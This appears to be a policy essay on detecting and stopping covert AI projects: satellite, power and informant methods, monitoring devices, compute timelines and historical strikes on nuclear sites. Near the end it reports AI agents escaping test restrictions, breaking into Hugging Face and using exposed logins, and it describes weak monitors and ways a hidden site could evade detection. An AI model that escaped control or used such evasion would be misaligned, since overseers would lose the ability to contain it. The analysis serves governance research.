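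Two of RAND's critics have since looked for approaches that depend less on finding the secret project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to discourage conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. A country that could withstand a rival's AGI would have less reason to bomb a suspicious building, and the rival would gain less from a secret lead. Such resilience would help much less if the owners of a hidden project lost control of a superintelligence.

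## Whether a hidden facility can be found

MIRI's agreement, Plan A and MAIM all depend on finding hidden data centres, although Plan A could still work if a few were missed. A data centre is full of expensive machines that run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. It therefore leaves traces in company records and in the landscape, and the people who built it or work there know about it. Most of these traces get weaker as the site gets smaller.

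### What searchers look for

| Evidence | What it reveals | Whose help searchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who bought the chips | Manufacturers and dealers |
| Satellite images | Cooling units, generators and power connections | Nobody |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that hardly varies | The power company |
| Inspections | The chips themselves | The host government |
| Spies and whistleblowers | What insiders know | An insider |

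A search can start with sales records because they don't depend on what the building looks like. Outsiders have already matched most of the world's AI chips to an owner. But a sales record doesn't show where the chips are now, and smugglers falsify theirs. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres also need many other specialised components, so their suppliers may hold useful documents too.

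Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features, visible in satellite images, that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling units also indicate how much power the site uses. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

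This public search has improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. An older version, which Koopmanschap and Barten used, covered about 15%.

Epoch AI's researchers usually begin with a tip, so the 46% does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site. The New York Times alerted them to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. They then searched images of one county until they found buildings like those Amazon had put up in Indiana. Company announcements and building permits lead them to many other sites, but the owners of a covert project would not announce it. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and that even some large ones have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

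Satellites are even less useful for finding data centres under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that these are possible but an unlikely way to evade an agreement. They also conclude that monitors would be much more likely to notice one during construction or maintenance than while it was running.

Electricity records help because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, somewhat above the round figure of 100 megawatts used so far. Few customers need that much. A power company would also notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap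 and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Electricity records can therefore support a suspicion, but they can't show that a site is doing AI work. A government searching inside a rival state would also have trouble getting the records.

An inspection is the best way to settle a suspicion about a particular building, because inspectors can go inside and look. Baker and colleagues also propose checking buildings against their design documents, as nuclear inspectors do, which could reveal a hidden room inside a declared data centre. But inspectors need other evidence to decide where to go.

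People are the remaining source of information, and a large project needs a lot of them. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 H100 chips that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. Technicians have to fix many such faults by hand. The project also needs builders, electricians, guards and researchers, and some of these people may work out what the site is for.

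A small project has a large advantage in keeping its secret. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks that year is 63%. If 50 know, it is only 5%. These figures are crude because people influence one another. A generous reward or a frightening accident might bring several witnesses forward at once, while a government that threatened their families might silence nearly all of them.

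### How much depends on the size of the site

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well these methods would work as a hidden facility got smaller. The table shows their conclusions for sites that the owners make no special effort to conceal.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What searchers would see from outside | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large industrial site | Good |
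| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment too big for the building | Mostly workable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | Much worse |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | Infeasible from outside |

The drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents is steep because smaller sites use different cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of bigger ones, so a row of towers beside a fairly small building is suspicious.

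A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses smaller cooling equipment, of a kind also found at supermarkets and offices. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioning resembles the units on 43% of American commercial buildings. A drone could photograph these units more clearly than a satellite, but the clearer image would do little to distinguish them from those on ordinary buildings.

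Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of other businesses whose electricity demand could look similar at that level.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They say the effects of concealment are very uncertain and need more research, and they give no probability that a facility of that size would escape detection. A state that tried to build one would still run a considerable risk of discovery.

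This uncertain range matters for enforcement because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft agreement's training limit within days. The draft's 16-chip limit is far below anything satellites could find, so enforcing it would depend almost entirely on sales records, inspections and informants.

As chips improve, sites too small for satellites to find will also be able to do more computing. Satellites and power companies detect heat and electricity use, but a project's abilities depend on how much computing it gets from that electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site with the newest chips would match the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. The problem would be much smaller if strict tracking kept new chips away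 from covert projects.

### The study behind the 10-megawatt figure

The claim that satellites can detect data centres as small as about 10 megawatts rests largely on one study. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program designed to recognise data centres in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of those four was a small university cluster.

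Four misses are weak evidence of how detectable small sites are. A classifier that could find 30% of them would still miss four in a row about a quarter of the time, and one that could find half would do so about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that gap.

The perfect score for sites above 10 megawatts also calls for caution. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many of these sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a program that finds only 86% of such sites would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all. Somebody had also already identified these sites, so the result doesn't show how well the program would find a site whose owner was trying to hide it.

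The study still shows that one researcher with a computer can recognise many large data centres from above. The cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect a sharp change at around this size. Koopmanschap and Barten interpret the figure similarly, saying that it shows what is possible at 10 megawatts but sets no lower limit on what a more determined search could find.

### What intelligence services might add

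A national intelligence service can gather much more evidence than a public researcher. It can direct satellites at suspicious places repeatedly, intercept messages, recruit insiders and compare the results with customs or bank records. Presumably for this reason, Scher and colleagues guess that such services could probably locate sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the services do not publish what they can find, so nobody outside them can check the guess.

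Some of the usual detection methods look less promising for AI than for weapons. The heavy network traffic of a training run mostly stays inside the building, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so intercepting outside communications may reveal little about the run. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from machinery, including some underground, but someone has to place them near the site. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion but are poorly suited to searching a whole country.

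AI may make hidden facilities easier to find. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about nuclear weapons, argues that pattern recognition across satellite images, acoustic sensors and intercepted signals threatens to expose submarines and mobile missile launchers that used to be safe. The same tools could compare the appearance of millions of buildings with their electricity use and recent deliveries. They would be most useful for finding combinations that analysts had no time to look for, such as an ordinary-looking warehouse whose owner had bought a lot of switchgear. They could not find a facility that left no trace in the available data.

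The experience of nuclear monitoring suggests that a hidden AI facility would be hard to find. Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022) studied whether machine learning could help analysts find nuclear sites in satellite images. Their paper, *The Applicability of Explainable Convolutional Neural Networks to Detecting Facilities*, calls the detection of undeclared nuclear facilities "one of the greatest challenges" in non-proliferation. Governments had by then worked on that problem for decades, with inspectors and large budgets. They could also look for the chemical traces that radioactive materials can leave, which AI chips do not.

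Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect detection methods would each catch some of what the others miss. This is plausible for a large project, which has to buy chips, build cooling, draw power and employ people, and could make a mistake in doing any of these. Smaller projects leave less evidence of every kind, so adding another method helps less.

### False alarms, warrants and strikes

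Even a good search can produce a list made up almost entirely of ordinary buildings. Suppose one hidden site is among 30,000 ordinary buildings. A search that always flags the hidden site, but also wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary buildings, produces 300 false alarms. Each building on the list then has only about a 0.3% chance of being the hidden site.

If a second test also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, three of the 300 false alarms would remain alongside the real site. Each of these four buildings would then have a 25% chance of being the real one. A third such test would raise that chance to about 97% for a building it also flagged.

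Real tests, however, tend to be wrong about the same buildings. A cold-storage warehouse has large cooling units that use electricity constantly, so it may look suspicious in both a satellite image and a power bill. Each extra test can also reject the building that investigators are looking for. If each of three tests had an independent 90% chance of recognising the hidden site, all three would recognise it only 73% of the time.

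A good informant can help more than a better camera. If an informant truthfully tells investigators that the site is one of 30 buildings in a town, a search that wrongly flags 1% of buildings would produce an average of 0.3 false alarms, and a flagged building would have about a 77% chance of being the real site. Larger facilities are also easier to find, partly because there are fewer places to confuse them with. The same 1% error rate across 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would produce only about 13 false alarms, though factories with similar cooling and power use would add more.

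For police working in their own country, a list of 301 buildings is a reasonable start. No sensible judge would issue 301 search warrants on this evidence, since almost all the owners would be innocent. But the police could check company registers and, where the law allowed it, ask power companies or equipment suppliers for records. They could also ask the owners to let them look round. They could probably rule out most of the buildings within weeks, and the evidence on the rest might justify a few warrants. A mistaken search would still be an intrusion, but the authorities could apologise and pay for any damage.

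International inspectors would have a harder time. If all 301 buildings were in one country, inspecting them all would take about 15 years under the draft agreement's limit of 20 inspections a year. Inspectors would have to narrow the list first, and a government hiding a facility could delay them by disputing the evidence for each visit.

Nobody could responsibly use such a list to choose targets for air strikes. Even after a second independent test, an attacker who bombed one of the four remaining buildings would have a 75% chance of hitting the wrong one, which might be a hospital or a food warehouse. Bombing all four would destroy the hidden site and three unrelated buildings. A government considering a strike abroad usually can't do the simple checks that police do at home.

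Even a secret data centre might have nothing to do with advanced AI. It could belong to code-breakers, naval weather forecasters or a company avoiding tax, and an attacker would probably need evidence from inside to know what it was for.

### What new monitoring devices can and cannot do

Engineers made a good deal of progress in 2026 on devices that check what known data centres are doing. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported for TIME on a small group building technology that could make a slowdown possible. In May, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on the subject for over 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists recomputation and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities directly, among the topics.

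These tools are meant for governments that don't trust each other. A government might agree to run only existing AI models in its data centres and train no new ones, but refuse to let a rival see its code or its citizens' messages. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes methods for checking such a promise. One is sampled recomputation, in which someone reruns a random sample of the work to check that the results match.

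An auditor may need to rerun only a small sample of a data centre's jobs. If an operator hides 500 forbidden jobs among the permitted ones and the auditor reruns a random 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing every forbidden job is less than 1%. This assumes that rerunning a forbidden job would expose it, and that the auditor has a complete record of what the data centre did.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another device to provide that record, a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of all the data that passes, which is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hash. The data goes to a secure facility that checks whether the work was allowed while protecting the operator's secrets. This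 is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of an undisclosed job out of the building through those wires.

Other designs are meant to make training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a half-trained model is erased before anyone can send it elsewhere. Its rough guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around such measures, unless AI greatly sped up their research, and that governments might need around a year to put them in place.

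The new tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready for a treaty yet. As David (in Somerville) noted in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a pause on training that began today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would then let governments turn the data centres back on safely.

A monitoring device has to be in the building it monitors, so someone must know the address, get permission to enter and find all the wires. Taps on every declared data centre in China would record nothing about an undeclared one, and perfect recomputation of every permitted job would not reveal a job run on chips the auditors didn't know about. Better devices would therefore not make a hidden 10-megawatt facility easier to find.

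Reliable monitoring of declared data centres could still hinder a covert project indirectly, by making it much harder to secretly use those centres to generate training data or test ideas. Chips that report their own location could also trigger an alarm when somebody moves or disconnects them, but only if they had that feature before they disappeared.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals paid more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. That is partly sensible, because most chips are in ordinary data centres and engineers can make steady progress on monitoring those. Koopmanschap and Barten caution against moving all the effort to detection, where further progress may be harder. But better monitoring of declared data centres gives a determined cheat more reason to use undeclared ones.

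## What a small hidden project could achieve, and how much time states would have

The 10,000 chips that searchers might miss could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days, if they were H100s running at 40% of their rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each. After 100 days they would have done about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A million chips would do 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> in the same time.

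The biggest training runs have grown a lot since GPT-4. The largest listed by Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Many of the newest leading models have no public estimate, so there may have been a larger run.

| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | GPT-4 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
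| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 months | 9½ months | 7 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 1 month | 9 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |

A hidden project with 10,000 chips may be more dangerous than a comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests, because a company can build a very good model with much less computing than Astra took. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's announcement, that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The owners of 10,000 hidden H100s could have trained any of these models in under ten months if they had known Anthropic's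 methods.

backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on counting chips. Another participant thought it meant that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's authors had assumed, so the pause in their plan could not last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed, because "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that with the better methods developers have found since, matching it would still take about 10<sup>26</sup>.

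This seems to be a bigger problem for Plan A, which tolerates some hidden chips, than for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets its limit at one hundredth of Anthropic's figure. But inspectors can apply that limit only to chips they know about.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* combines a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms with a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in the computing power a dollar buys. With the improvement in algorithms alone, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

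Five more years of progress at the same pace would cut the compute needed to match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the draft agreement's limit for an unmonitored site, could perform that much computation in about two years. The run would be below the draft's threshold for an outright ban, although it would still require approval. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limits, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

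The threefold figure comes from research published in 2024, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss falls when a company uses more chips as well as when it finds better methods, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. But efficiency seems to account for a lot of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

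OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how far they go before their ability to monitor AI catches up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out that loss leaves out what a model learns through reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could suit companies that are willing to share their results, but it would be of little use against a covert project, because nobody can measure the loss of a model they don't know exists. States looking for hidden projects would still have to count chips, even though chip counts are becoming a less reliable guide to what those projects can do.

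A project could also spread its training over several sites. Google trained its early Gemini models in more than one data centre, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a project that divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about five megawatts, which is below the level at which satellite detection starts to work well. If the split made training 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it. However, each site would need its own staff. If 50 people at each site knew the project's purpose, a thousand people would know the secret. On the earlier assumption that each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing it per year, at least one would probably do so within a year.

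The cheapest way to save on training is to start with someone else's model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, have publicly available weights. Downloading either would save a hidden project with 10,000 H100s about two weeks of computing and perhaps years of research. More recent open models are considerably stronger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A project that stole the weights of a leading company's best unreleased model would save far more and could start with a model at the frontier.

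Running the model would still take chips, but that is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's researchers found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Research that needs few chips

A hidden project that could not steal new methods would have to invent them, which might not take much hardware. The best evidence for this is an early study that MIRI cites, in which about two-thirds of recent advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

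Ten thousand H100s could run more than 12,000 experiments of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year, a size sufficient for about two-thirds of those advances. To use all that capacity, 50 researchers would each have to devise about 240 experiments, nearly one every working day. For this kind of work, a small covert project would run short of people and good ideas long before chips.

The study probably underestimates the resources that research requires, because it starts from innovations that worked, and a laboratory may have tried dozens of others first. Counting innovations also gives a minor trick the same weight as a breakthrough. If the remaining third includes most of the important advances, small projects would miss most of the progress. MIRI says this early research has many caveats.

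Large experiments would use up the hidden chips' computing time much faster. The same 10,000 H100s could run only about 12 experiments of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year, leaving nothing for the final model. A company with a million chips could run more than a thousand. If researchers need many such tests to learn which methods still work in large models, the hidden project would have to choose its experiments very carefully, because a few bad choices would set it back a year.

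### Why a small project should fall behind

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a "performance effect" that helps the largest developers. When a better algorithm becomes widely available, everyone can do more with their chips, so whoever has the most chips can still build the most capable model. On this view, better algorithms let a small project do what the leaders did some time ago but don't help it catch up with them.

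A project that could not buy new chips would also have a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, a project that started with 1% of it would have less than 0.2% two years later, even if none of its chips failed.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. A leading company also pays for failed runs, smaller experiments, training data and hundreds of skilled staff. Money alone would not stop a government. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and electricity for a 10-megawatt site would cost about $9 million a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Experienced researchers would be harder to get than money, because they are scarce and the project would have to recruit them secretly.

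A small hidden project could fall years behind the leading AI developer. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For a rough estimate, suppose that this growth continues, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that the hidden project has 1% of the leader's training compute and copies every new method immediately. It would start about 20 months behind. If it acquired no more chips, it would be more than four and a half years behind after five years.

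But by then the hidden project would have passed the leader's starting level, which would take about four years using only its original chips and other people's improvements. Whether this matters depends on whether the danger comes from having the world's best AI or from having AI above some fixed level of ability.

A government that wants to use superintelligence to dominate its rivals needs a lead over them. If they have equally good systems and a hundred times more chips to run them on, its secret model will not give it much power. But an AI that nobody can control, or one that can design a biological weapon, could be dangerous even if others had built more capable ones. If a secret project had only 1% of the world's compute, or 0.1%, that would be reassuring about the risk of domination but not about these other dangers.

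A halt makes the fixed level matter more, because the leading developers stop advancing. The project also can't draw on new discoveries from them, so the time it needs depends on its own rate of progress. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train with today's methods, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's total, and the project is willing to spend nine and a half months on the final training run. The table shows how long the project would first have to spend improving its algorithms.

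| Yearly improvement in algorithms | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1 year |

Nobody knows the threshold, and there may not be one that a developer could reach just by making training more efficient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's research agenda, lists how long an actor would need to reach a particular level of ability as an open question. Plan A estimates about 14 years for a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is more optimistic than most estimates in the table.

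The rate of algorithmic progress makes more difference than the number of chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, having ten times as many chips saves the project two years. Raising the yearly improvement from 1.5-fold to threefold saves a 10,000-chip project seven years. A few dozen researchers cut off from the rest of the field would struggle to match the threefold rate, which thousands of people achieved with far more hardware. A small team would need stolen methods or capable AI assistance for the lower rows of the table to be plausible.

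Companies clearly think their methods would help others catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might speed up other AI developers. A spy who obtained that evidence could help a covert project more than a shipment of chips would.

### The race between detection and completion

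States would need time to find a project, decide what to do and act. They can decide and act quickly when the target is obvious. The June order to Anthropic took effect the same day, and the draft by Scher and colleagues gives a suspected country only days to explain itself or admit inspectors. But the draft sets no deadline for the council to agree on an inspection, and a president would probably take longer to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country than to order a company to switch off a model.

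Finding the site is likely to take much longer. In the earlier example, a search produces a list of 301 buildings, one of which is the hidden facility. If inspectors visited 20 a year in random order, they would have about a 13% chance of reaching it within two years and a 27% chance within four. Police could get through the same list in weeks. A project that needs four years therefore leaves plenty of time for a domestic investigation, but perhaps too little for international inspectors unless they have good intelligence.

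The search also has to begin early enough. Suppose a project needs four years, and states need 18 months after the first clue to find the site, three months to authorise action and one month to act. They would stop the project in time if the first clue arrived within 26 months of its start.

Suppose that after two years the project's own AI systems make its research ten times faster. The remaining two years of work would take about ten weeks, and the project would finish in its 27th month. To stop it in time, states would now have needed the first clue by about the fourth month, when the project might have been little more than a building under renovation. Outsiders might not see the change, so they could believe they still had time to stop the project when it was already too late.

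The numbers are invented, but the leading companies already report some acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once AI systems could do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

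A small project would probably speed up less than Anthropic has. Its AI researchers would have to share chips with their experiments, so if it had 10,000 H100s, running more researchers would leave fewer chips for testing ideas. A thousand AI researchers would not help much if they spent most of their time waiting for results. A hidden project's speed would therefore depend largely on how far more thinking can replace more experiments. AI companies' experience does not settle this question, because they have added researchers and chips at the same time.

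States could gain time by acting on weaker evidence. If they skipped the last six months of investigation in the example, the deadline for the first clue would move from the fourth month to the tenth. But they would bomb or raid more buildings that held no secret project, and a government that expected this might refuse to let inspectors in at all. It would be better to agree in advance on what evidence justifies an inspection, who may authorise a raid and which units would carry it out. In the example, reducing authorisation from three months to a week would save nearly as much time as cutting three months of investigation, with no loss of accuracy.

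Chip controls also help by making the project take longer. In the middle row of the table, cutting a project from 100,000 chips to 10,000 adds two years, during which a supplier might keep a suspicious invoice or an engineer might quit and talk.

### Seizing a building after the model has left it

A raid during training can stop a project, but by a week after training ends, the model may already have been moved elsewhere. A two-terabyte file of weights takes less than half an hour to copy over a fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second. Investigators who seize the original can't easily tell how many copies exist, and the people who know have good reason to lie.

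A stolen or copied model would still need hardware. If it could run only on a rack of advanced chips, states that tracked such chips could limit where it ran and how many copies ran at once. The raid would also scatter the team and take away the computers it needed to train a successor. The raid would therefore be well worth doing if the model were about as capable as a good human researcher, because the owners would still need months or years to develop superintelligence. If the model were already superintelligent and had started to act elsewhere, the value of the raid would be much less certain.

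AI systems have already acted outside their developers' control on a small scale. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu.

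OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), when the company's monitoring system reports a dangerous agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But such monitoring is far from reliable. In a test of Anthropic's system, the monitors had ten attempts to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. Axios also notes that there is no single off switch, because a powerful AI may run on many computers.

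If an agent attacks other networks from a data centre, cutting off the data centre stops it, provided that it has not copied itself elsewhere. If a company such as OpenAI runs the agent, the authorities know whom to contact. If the agent belonged to a covert project, they might see the attack before they knew that the project existed, and would first have to trace the attack to its source.

In a RAND crisis exercise built around this problem, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND set that delay in advance, so it does not show how long a real investigation would take. But RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying the attacker was a key need in shaping an international response. An air strike on the suspected owner during that week could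 have started a war without stopping the agents.

### What force could do against a system that had spread

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options that the United States might be able to use quickly, on its own and worldwide if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the government's survival. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to offer a reliable solution.

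The most violent option would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer thought this might not be viable. Nobody can predict how much equipment the pulses would destroy, and ordinary building materials would protect some of it. As an extreme illustration, he calculated that it would take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack. The pulses would also damage the electricity grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and the AI might recover from backups.

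Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubted that the United States could do it alone. The internet has more than a thousand active exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and it can redirect traffic when some of them fail. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic or translate website names into numerical addresses might be more feasible, but a capable AI might find ways round that. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and much else struggled to function.

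Vermeer thought that specialised AI tools were somewhat more likely to work, though highly speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would search for the rogue AI and delete it. This second kind would have to be powerful enough to win while staying under human control, and he suspected that these requirements might conflict. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal from scattered machines.

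He deliberately chose an extreme case, in which the AI has already spread widely and could survive without human maintenance. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thought were usually better when the authorities could identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to the situation states would face if they took too long to find a newly finished system, but not to a system that is still in one building or a model that needs scarce chips.

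Vermeer also concluded that governments should coordinate their responses before a crisis, and that preventing one was paramount. A crisis caused by a covert project would be easier to prevent if the project's chips could stop working without anybody having to find them. In 2024, CNAS proposed chips that would need valid authorisation to operate, according to Axios. If the authorisation expired regularly, chips that had disappeared from official records would eventually switch themselves off. Versions of this technology exist, but CNAS said engineers would have to strengthen it against sophisticated tampering. Countries would also have to ensure that manufacturers built it into all advanced chips. Chips sold without it would keep running.

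## What air strikes have done to secret weapons programmes

As far as anyone knows, no state has bombed a covert AI project, so the closest evidence comes from the few attacks on nuclear programmes. In a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counted only three that were narrowly aimed at such a programme. These were the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and its strike on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is also relevant, because the weapons it was meant to remove did not exist.

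Most of these targets were not secret. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers a wider range of attacks, and many of the programmes in it were peaceful and open to international inspectors.

### Osirak, 1981

Iraq's Osirak reactor was public knowledge. French and Italian engineers were building it just outside Baghdad, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was monitoring it. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and Israeli jets destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started up.

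*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The study called Iraq's efforts "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). The reactor was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq later acquired a better one. In September 1981, three months after the strike, Iraq set up a secret weapons programme with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein, according to an article by Braut-Hegghammer quoted in the New Statesman. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The new programme relied on enriching uranium, which was slower but did not depend on a large, visible, foreign-built reactor.

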